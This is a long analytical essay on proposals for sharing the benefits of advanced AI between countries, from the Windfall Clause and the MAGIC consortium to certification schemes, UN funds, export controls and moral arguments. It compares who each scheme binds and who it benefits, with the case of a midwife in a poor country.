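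Certification works by excluding uncertified countries from trade, not by offering gifts, so a certified country may only keep trade it already had. Suppose AI trade is worth 10 to a country and accepting the rules costs it 3. If donors offer a gift worth 4, the country ends up with 11 by joining and 10 by refusing. If other states threaten to take away trade worth 4, it ends up with 7 by joining and 6 by refusing. Joining leaves it 1 better off than refusing in both cases, but under the threat it is worse off than before the scheme existed, unless the extra safety makes up the difference. Exclusion is also cheaper for its organisers, because somebody has to pay for a gift to every member, whereas a threat costs little if everyone gives in.

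Trager and colleagues hoped to balance controlling dangerous AI against spreading its benefits and giving affected communities a voice. Their summary contains no fund or transfer for this purpose. A poor country could therefore fail certification because it couldn't afford a competent regulator, and then lose access to chips that its hospitals and universities needed. Ho and colleagues had seen that future rules might limit access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate governance, and they wanted their own standards body to help such countries comply. According to Maas and Villalobos, the certifying organisation could also do the monitoring for governments not yet able to. This help might be worth more to a poor member than anything else the scheme provided.

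The proposal's weakest point is that its success depends on who joins first. If the United States and Europe started the organisation without China, a country that traded mainly with China could ignore it, and China could start a rival. Enforcement at the border would also be difficult, because a customs officer can't tell from looking at a shirt whether an uncertified country's AI helped to design it.

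### One laboratory for everyone

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) asked states to give up the most. They proposed that all development of advanced AI stop except at a single secure laboratory, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Dennis later led the 2025 study of benefit-sharing options.

Signatories would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, about three times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of top speed, could do that in about a month. Signatories would also restrict exports of AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. As researchers learned to build capable models with less computing power, the consortium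 would have to lower the limit, so its members would give up more over time.

In return, members would share what the laboratory produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the laboratory to begin with specialised systems for science, similar to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. These might lead to medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. Later, if the laboratory could build safe general-purpose systems, they might automate much of the economy, and members would divide the gains fairly. Smaller countries would also get some influence over a technology they could not shape alone.

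Discoveries are a poor incentive to sign because they are easy to share. Once scientists publish the design of a new drug, people in countries that never signed can read it too. Anyone can already use AlphaFold's database of protein structures for free. The consortium could keep its discoveries secret from outsiders, but that would mean withholding treatments from patients to punish their governments.

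Timing is a more serious weakness. Members would stop their own projects immediately, while the laboratory would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it failed, it would wait for a breakthrough. A government could give up advanced AI in the first year and receive nothing for decades. The countries with the best AI companies would give up the most, and the plan would need their agreement. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address political feasibility, but they suggest that the United States and a few others might begin with moratoriums of their own.

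They also concede that inclusion conflicts with security. They propose letting many countries join the moratorium but admitting only a few carefully vetted scientists to the most advanced research. Most members would therefore have to trust the laboratory to tell them what it had discovered.

The Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more instructive precedent than Hausenloy and colleagues make it. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, much as the consortium would restrict trade in chips. But from 1991 richer members also paid into a fund that covered developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes, and China and India joined once the fund existed. The MAGIC proposal has the trade restrictions but no such fund, and its benefits would come from the laboratory whenever it produced any.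 TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, is an odd precedent to choose. Hausenloy and colleagues credit it with helping developing countries obtain medicines, but it also obliged many of them to introduce the drug patents that kept prices high.

### Bletchley and the £80 million

Governments did not adopt any of these plans in 2023. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England on November 1 and 2 for the first AI Safety Summit. China and the United States attended, as did three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Rwanda was the only participant on the UN's list of least developed countries.

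*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) covers both safety and development, but uses different language for each. On safety, the countries "resolve" to intensify their cooperation and support an international network of scientific research. On development, they note the importance of closing the digital divide and "welcome" policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". They also mention that AI might advance the SDGs. Both items on their agenda for frontier AI concern risk. They promised no money or access to anyone, and attached no conditions.

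*UK pledges £38 million for AI projects including labs in Africa* (Lloyd, 2023) describes AI for Development, an £80 million programme that Britain, Canada and the Gates Foundation unveiled in a separate announcement as the summit opened. Britain's share was £38 million. According to B&FT, a Ghanaian business newspaper, one goal was to bring the benefits of AI to 700 million people who speak 46 African languages. The full £80 million comes to about 11 pence for each of them. Other goals B&FT reported included supporting at least eight university laboratories and helping at least ten countries write sound regulations.

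This was ordinary aid, and recipients did not have to accept limits on AI in return. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the British foreign ministry's first annual review, describes a five-year partnership with a Canadian development agency. Britain would pay £53 million of the £63.6 million total. By April 2025 the partnership had 12 laboratories at public universities in 11 African countries, two of them funded with Canadian money alone. Its researchers had contributed to AI strategies for six countries and the African Union. Projects included a tool that translates spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language and a tool for growing and selling a local pepper, which women farmers in Nigeria helped design.

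The ministry graded the programme A+ based on laboratories opened and projects started, because it had set no first-year milestones for the wider results it hoped to achieve. The projects reached 1,100 people that year, exactly the target, but all through work from an earlier phase. Only one innovation, from a maternal health organisation, grew to a useful scale. These results are reasonable for a new programme, and training local researchers avoids the mistake of delivering equipment that nobody asked for. It is far too early to say whether the benefits will reach 700 million people.

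The budget is also under pressure. USAID, the American aid agency, was one of the original funders but left after the US government restructured it. Bond's *New FCDO Annual Report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026) reports that British aid will fall to 0.3% of national income by 2027/28. ICTworks, a website on digital development, found that the ministry had allocated £70 million over three years to its technology directorate, including £24 million in 2026/27. The £24 million is about 0.35% of the ministry's programme aid for that year. If Britain spends its £53 million evenly, AI for Development will need about £11 million a year, nearly half of the directorate's 2026/27 allocation.

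### China's offer of equal rights

China made a broader offer two weeks before Bletchley. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It called for countries to share knowledge, release AI technology as open source and help developing countries, and it supported talks at the UN about an international institution. China asked little in return, mainly that AI suppliers respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sold to.

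China's initiative is almost the opposite of certification. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. These objections would probably apply to both the import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues and the MAGIC consortium's chip controls. China had an obvious interest in this position because the United States had begun to restrict its access to advanced chips in 2022 and tightened the rules on October 17, 2023, the day before President Xi Jinping announced the initiative. In July, China's ambassador to the UN had complained to the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive small clubs (Zhang 2023, *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*).

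A self-interested offer can still be useful. Open-source models, for example, help universities that can't afford commercial ones. But a country with the right to develop AI still needs chips, electricity and trained staff. China named no sum of money and no date, so a poor country could not have complained later that China had broken its word.

### The UN's resolutions, fund and forums

The UN's advisory body published its interim report in December 2023. It set out principles and functions for international institutions, including cooperation on talent, computing power and data so that more countries could take part. The report did not choose an institution or say who would pay for one. *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, by Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues, all members of the body, presented five principles to a wider audience.

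The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. China led the second, in July, on international cooperation to build poorer countries' capacity. Later that week, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) repeated China's call for a stronger voice for developing countries. Both resolutions encouraged governments to help developing countries but did not oblige them to.

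Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, see this competition as a form of soft power, like foreign aid. They worry that poorer countries will have to choose between an American and a Chinese supplier and end up dependent on one of them. This is a real danger, though a country with two offers may also get better terms than a country with one, as long as it can still switch suppliers.

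In September 2024 the advisory body's final report recommended a global fund for AI, to pay for skills, data and computing power in countries that lacked them. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, later set the target at $3 billion. That is about 40 times what Britain has committed to AI for Development over five years, but small beside the investments of the largest AI companies. Contributions would be voluntary, as they were to the Digital Solidarity Fund, so no one would be obliged to meet the target.

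Regional plans have been more ambitious. In February 2026 the African Development Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and their partners launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative, through which they hope to mobilise $10 billion for Africa. Officials from the bank and UNDP met in October to try to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). The bank projects that widespread use of AI could add up to $1 trillion to African economies. A project that expected to earn part of that could attract loans and private investment, but a village school with no revenue would still need a grant.

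Governments made more progress on forums. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, they planned an international scientific panel and a regular global dialogue. The Elders welcomed both as timely. The panel's 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026, according to Mills. The General Assembly scheduled the first meetings of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Any country can use the Dialogue to raise its lack of computing power or skills, but the Dialogue has no power to make another country supply them. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report from the UN on September 30, shows that a seat in these discussions had not satisfied developing countries.

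UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's findings from November 2026. AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and their safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. Better data and testing in those languages could therefore help with both development and safety, and a country could take part without building a frontier model, for instance by having native speakers write test questions. The panel also found that specialised AI tools had brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, but that access alone did not ensure that a country would benefit.

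India hosted the next major summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Guterres appealed for his fund. Wiaterek and Snoeij had hoped that India could demand better terms for developing countries, because it was OpenAI's second-largest market and the largest market open to the big technology companies. The summit put access at the centre of its agenda. In their declaration, governments took note of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading AI more widely, which promotes access to basic AI resources. India's bargaining power comes from its hundreds of millions of customers, and a deal that secured cheaper services for them would not necessarily help Malawi or Laos.

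China has meanwhile set up its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Mills reports began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. Most of the bodies experts have proposed do not exist, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*. The institute expects many countries outside the AI frontier to refuse to join an international regime unless they get a share of the benefits. If the institute is right, governments that delay sharing until they agree on safety rules may never reach that agreement.

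### Access on one government's terms

While the UN discussed voluntary funds, the two leading AI powers were deciding for themselves who could use their technology. Wiaterek and Snoeij observe that governments tightly control the spread of AI because it has military as well as civilian uses. In November 2026 the United States introduced another rule to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips.

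The rule resembles the certification scheme's ban on exporting inputs, but without the certificate. Under the plan of Trager and colleagues, a group of states would set a common standard, and an excluded country could regain access by meeting it. Under the rule, one government decides alone, and an excluded country has no agreed way to regain access.

A month earlier, China had proposed controls of its own on AI exports. Such controls let the state, rather than the developer, decide who may have a technology. China called in 2023 for equal rights to develop AI, and how far the controls conflict with that will depend on what the final rules cover. Other countries may rely on American chips, Chinese models or both, but they have no vote on either government's rules.

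## What changed when states replaced the winning firm

Under the Windfall Clause, the obligation fell on a company that had already won. Most of the 2023 plans dealt with governments, which can act before anyone wins but can also choose whom to exclude. Comparing the schemes on the same six questions shows which terms changed.

| Scheme | Whom does it bind? | What triggers the duty? | What changes hands? | Who receives it? | For what reason? | Who enforces it? |
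|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Solidarity Fund (2003) | Suppliers to public bodies that adopt its clause | Each digital contract | 1% of the contract | Mostly projects in poor countries | Solidarity and future markets | The public body, through the contract |
| Bostrom's clause for states (2014) | States that agree to it | GDP above, say, 90% of the world's | The excess | Everyone, equally | Insurance and fairness | Unspecified |
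| Windfall Clause (2020) | Firms that sign | Profit above 0.1% of gross world product | A rising share of profit | Humanity, through a distributor | The common good | The distributor, in court |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Nobody, legally | Unmet need | Expertise, funding, data, infrastructure | Less advanced countries | Solidarity | Nobody, though members report |
| Stafford and Trager's pact (2022) | Leader and laggard | Each discovery by the leader | Older technology | The laggard | Avoiding a race | Each side, by threatening to race |
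| Frontier AI Collaborative, conditional access (2023) | Member states and the Collaborative | Accepting the rules | Safe, powerful AI | Member states | Support for the rules | Unspecified; it could withdraw access |
| Certification (2023) | Certified states | Meeting the standards | Trade in AI goods and chips | Certified states | Safer civilian AI | Members, through trade bans |
| MAGIC (2023) | Signatories | Joining the moratorium | Discoveries, later economic gains | Members | Safety | Members, through limits on chips and computing |

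The recipients changed the most. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a windfall to benefit humanity broadly, and one of their three distributors would have held the money in equal shares for every living person. In the 2022 pact and the three 2023 plans, the benefit goes only to states that accept rules or pose a threat.

Bostrom's 2014 clause bound states and still gave everyone an equal share, so binding states did not by itself rule out equal shares. Equal shares disappeared when sharing became part of an exchange in which governments had to change their behavior, because a benefit that people get whatever their government does gives that government no reason to change.

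### A midwife whose government refuses

A midwife in a poor country could live under a government that wants AI for its army and rejects any outside limits on it, even though she had no part in that decision.

She could still receive money under the Windfall Clause. In the example of a firm that owes $488 billion in 2060, a trust that divided all of it equally among 10 billion people would give each about $49 a year. If the firm had a 1% chance of making that profit, her expected gain would be 49 cents. Her government might block or seize the payment, but its refusal to sign a treaty would not reduce what she was owed.

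Stafford and Trager's pact gives her nothing, since her country can neither win an AI race nor cause a serious AI accident. The Frontier AI Collaborative might bring her clinic a system that works in her language if it put development first. But Ho and colleagues lean towards excluding governments that are likely to misuse AI, and if hers were excluded, she would get nothing. Under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, her hospital may no longer be able to import chips, which could leave her worse off than she is now. The MAGIC consortium would also restrict chips, although she could benefit from any medical discoveries it published.

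People already lose access to AI because of where they live. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025, the excluded lists for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all included Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Syrians were still shut out four weeks after their president, Bashar al-Assad, had fled the country and his government had fallen.

In most poor countries, price was a bigger obstacle than politics. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. The midwife could probably have used the limited free version. A conditional scheme would have to offer something much better than that version to persuade her government to make a concession on its army.

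### What governments could add

A company that signs the Windfall Clause can give away money, but it would need governments to stop a careless competitor from buying chips. The United States needed help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict chip exports to China, according to Dennis and colleagues, so a handful of governments already hold much of the power that certification would require.

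Governments can also act before any company earns a windfall. Under the Clause, no technology company would have owed anything in 2018. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 to widen access to AI and build skills in developing countries, though this is a small amount for so many recipients.

States sometimes have a selfish reason to share, even with rivals. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on the positions of satellites, because a collision in orbit could harm everyone. Dennis and colleagues suggest that AI for cyber defence or for detecting epidemics could bring similar mutual benefits. This may be the most promising way for a scheme between states to reach the midwife. If her clinic's data help to catch an epidemic early, other countries gain from supplying the system whether or not her government signs an agreement.

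### What the exchange gave up

A signed Windfall Clause would have fixed in advance how much a company owed, and anyone with the company's accounts and an estimate of gross world product could have worked out the sum. How much a government gives depends on its budget and its voters. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid.

Government help also serves the government's foreign policy. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million of financing to help poorer countries buy American AI and computing technology. Such loans can be useful, but they exist partly to help American companies compete with Chinese ones. A clinic might have been better served by a free model from elsewhere.

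Dennis and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a leading state restricts a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that preserves its lead. The state could call this benefit sharing, although the recipient would have been better off if the state had done nothing.

The Windfall Clause avoids these dangers in theory, but no leading AI company had signed it. Dennis and colleagues found in early 2025 that only OpenAI had a corporate structure that required it to pass on returns above a threshold, and OpenAI dropped that requirement later that year. The equal claims and definite sum that the 2023 plans gave up had therefore existed only in a proposal. A fair comparison with an imperfect scheme between states would include the risk that companies won't sign the clause or that courts won't uphold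 it.

### Why the plans turned to states

One explanation is that no single winner emerged. Several companies were building advanced AI by 2023, and dividing the profits among them greatly reduces what they would owe under the Clause. Suppose AI profits come to 10% of gross world product. Under the illustrative function of 2020, one firm earning all of it would owe about 1.8% of gross world product. Five equal firms would together owe about 1%. Ten would together owe only 0.09%, because none of the ten would enter the 20% bracket.

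This is a weakness in the Clause, but it doesn't explain the turn to states very well. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected a few dominant firms, and a later draft could have added the industry's profits together. Having several winners also doesn't create a need for inspectors or import bans.

Export controls explain more of the change. When the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022, it showed that a government could decide who got a vital ingredient of AI. The certification scheme and MAGIC both rely on that power. But interest in bargains between states predates the controls, since Zaidi and Dafoe published their study of the Baruch Plan in 2021. The controls gave people already thinking about such bargains a practical way to enforce them.

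Those people were often specialists in international relations. Trager, Ho and Allison Carnegie, a political scientist at Columbia University, worked on both the Collaborative and the certification scheme. People who have studied nuclear treaties will naturally think of technology as something to trade for restraint. Training can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dafoe co-wrote the Windfall Clause report, the Baruch Plan study and the paper on the Collaborative within about three and a half years.

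In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues were addressing companies and the people who might influence them. By 2023, the audience had shifted to ministers and UN officials, who were asking what kind of institution they should build. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos thought that the attention to AI had made governments more open to new landmark bodies than in previous years, but they warned that states usually prefer to adapt existing ones.

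The need to win over poorer states best explains why development and safety appeared in the same plans. Dennis and colleagues point out that countries with small AI industries may refuse to join a safety agreement, or quietly evade it, if they think it will keep those industries small. Such a country can still matter because it might, for example, resell restricted chips or host a data centre for a company that wants to avoid the rules. Offering it AI, money or training gives it a reason to cooperate.

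These explanations fit together fairly well. Arms control supplied the model, chip controls made it look workable, and the need for member states brought development into the plans. The number of leading firms probably mattered least. If this is right, the 2023 plans discuss poorer countries partly because a treaty needs members, and someone working on that problem could have reached the same plans without reading Heeks or Bostrom.

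### A shared category

Maas and Villalobos put five proposals under the heading "distribution of benefits and access". These were Stafford and Trager's pact, the Frontier AI Collaborative, the Elders' agency, a benefit-sharing model that the researcher Sumaya Nur Adan was still developing, and an American commission's plan to coordinate aid for AI that respects democratic values. They distinguished bodies that share freely, such as Gavi, from those, such as the IAEA's fuel bank, that attach conditions because somebody could misuse what they share.

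Maas and Villalobos grouped institutions by what they do, so a shared heading is not evidence that the founders knew of each other. They would have placed a vaccine charity next to a nuclear fuel bank even if there were no such link.

The main text of their review doesn't mention the Windfall Clause, partly because they were looking for new international bodies and the Clause is a contract for companies. The review does mention a windfall when it summarizes Stafford and Trager, but there it is money that a leading state pays a lagging one to stay out of a race. Someone who learned about benefit sharing only from this review would think of shared AI wealth as a tool of diplomacy.

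Other writers still discussed the original idea. *Democratising AI* (2023), which appeared four months before the plan for the Collaborative, discusses the Clause as a way to distribute AI profits, partly to avoid widening the gap between leading and lagging nations. It also gives a reason that O'Keefe and colleagues had not emphasised. Generative AI draws its value from text and images that people have produced over centuries, so sharing the profits would compensate them for their work.

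By 2024 the word "windfall" was being applied to states rather than firms. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that earlier work had mostly treated international benefit sharing as a matter of welfare or equality, and instead considers what the American government could gain from it. It argues that sharing could draw other states into a coalition for safe AI, and could protect America's lead, which would allow more time for safety work. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists this post alongside O'Keefe's and credits the original idea to Bostrom.

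That is evidence that the conversation was continuous, but the bargain had changed. Bostrom wanted everyone to promise to share before anyone knew who would win. In the new bargain, a country that already leads shares some of its gains to stay ahead.

O'Keefe made a similar move. He had been the lead author of a contract meant to benefit everyone, but Dennis and colleagues credit him with a 2024 proposal for an American-led agreement modelled on Atoms for Peace, in which an alliance would promote safe AI and keep high-risk models from non-members. He may well have thought the world needed both the contract and the alliance.

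### Where development and strategy met

Researchers from the two traditions had also begun to write together. In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) described the problem as a few countries dominating both AI development and decisions about it. Their co-authors included Ben Garfinkel, from the Windfall Clause team, and Chinasa T. Okolo, who has studied how weak digital infrastructure limits what people gain from AI.

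Okolo and Claire Dennis then worked on the 2025 study of benefit-sharing options with Katya Klinova, who was by then at the United Nations and whom O'Keefe and colleagues had thanked in their 2020 report. Dennis, Okolo, Klinova and their colleagues identify three reasons to share. AI could speed up growth and progress on the SDGs, help countries shape technology for themselves, or serve the foreign policy of the state that shares it. They call the first two reasons altruistic.

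Their framework connects the windfall and development traditions more closely than anything written in 2023. They treat the Windfall Clause as one way to share money and suggest several ways governments could do the same. For example, a group of governments could set up a fund to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would grow as the companies did, so it would have the most to distribute when AI was disrupting the economy most. Unlike the Clause, this would not require a promise from the companies, but somebody would have to pay for the shares before they became valuable.

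Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, went a step further and made safety part of the definition. For them, benefit sharing means the fair distribution of AI's gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars:

1. Redistribution of economic gains, which is the concern of the Windfall Clause.
2. Technology transfer and training, which is the concern of digital development. They also set out what a country needs before it can make use of AI.
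3. Non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, which comes from arms control.

The 19 authors include people from several parts of this history. Anna Yelizarova had worked on the Windfall Trust, and José Jaime Villalobos had co-written both the certification plan and the 2023 review of institutions. The group very likely knew where each of these three pillars came from.

The second and third pillars can conflict. Skilled engineers and ample computing power would help a country adapt AI to its own hospitals, but they would also help it build a dangerous model. Putting both aims in one framework is useful because it forces people to discuss the conflict, though somebody still has to decide how much capability each country should get.

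The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) shows what experts in this field asked for in practice. ("Global Majority" is a name for the countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live.) It selects four ideas from an Oxford workshop for the 2026 summit in India:

- A public infrastructure for AI, modelled on India's digital payment system, would offer shared datasets, models in many languages and credits for computing power.
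- A review led by Global Majority experts would record how AI had helped and harmed people in their countries.
- New licensing arrangements, including pools of patents like those that have widened access to medicines, would let more countries use proprietary AI.
- Countries would form coalitions around shared needs, such as computing power or reliable electricity, instead of dividing into North and South.

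All four are sensible, and people in digital development would recognise most of them. None includes the windfall tradition's main idea, which is to take a share of profits. These experts left it out of what they put before governments, perhaps because they expected governments to reject it.

### Five arguments for a universal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who both work at Google DeepMind, approached the subject through moral philosophy. They gave five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology.

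One argument is that people have human rights to things like health and education, and technology is sometimes the only or best feasible way to provide them. This gives very poor people a strong claim, but only until their rights are met. Another is that it is wrong to waste a chance to do enormous good at a relatively small cost. This argument has no such limit, but critics doubt that generosity is a duty, especially when the technology was expensive to build.

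They also appeal to luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a rich country, and no child chooses where to be born. They also argue that inventors owe something in return because they depend on knowledge accumulated over centuries and on the present work of miners, teachers and taxpayers around the world. Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the rules of the world economy are unjust to many poor people, and that those who benefit from the rules or are able to help should do something about it.

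None of these arguments depends on whether a person's government has signed a treaty. The argument from luck even counts against the strictest forms of conditional access, because the midwife chose neither her government nor her birthplace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing dangerous knowledge, but they think its owners should then find another way to help, such as a less risky tool or service. If governments fail in their duties, the responsibility may pass to the companies that control the technology.

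Their definition of a benefit brings the two traditions together. They say that a material benefit is one a person can actually enjoy, citing Jan van Dijk and Mark Warschauer, two scholars of the digital divide. They add that redistributing the financial returns from technology could also provide such a benefit, citing O'Keefe and colleagues. A windfall fund that accepted this definition could not count a laptop as a success if its owner had no electricity.

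But they take little from the Clause's terms. They mention the Windfall Trust as one possible mechanism and leave open how much anyone owes. They include Bostrom's argument that people deserve compensation for the risks of a new technology only in a list of further arguments they don't develop.

### The same words for different aims

On a more sceptical reading, the traditions may have come to share a vocabulary while their aims still differed. The phrase "benefit sharing" was already used in biodiversity law, where the Nagoya Protocol of 2010 deals with what researchers and companies owe a country when they use its plants or other genetic resources. Writers on AI could have taken the phrase from there without borrowing anything from one another.

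Wiaterek and Snoeij, who later helped write the 2025 framework, provide the best support for this reading. They argue that poorer countries mostly want control over AI and the ability to develop their own, while the leading powers want influence. A plan that strengthens the United States' position can still be called benefit sharing. They point out that in global health, too, developing countries have supplied genetic resources but usually haven't received the resulting products, such as those used against pandemics.

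These aims can conflict. Suppose a poor country uses shared computing power to build its own AI and then stops buying from its American supplier. Someone who cares about self-determination would call this a success, but an American official who approved the programme to gain influence might call it a failure and cancel it. Dennis and colleagues similarly note that the power to pressure recipients looks like a danger or an advantage, depending on one's side.

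This reading fits the 2023 plans well, since even the Collaborative's two purposes conflicted, but it fits the later work less well. Dennis and colleagues state the conflict openly, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use research on the digital divide to say what a share of AI's wealth would have to achieve. This later work goes beyond a common vocabulary, but it came two or three years after the plans for states, and no government has adopted it as a rule.
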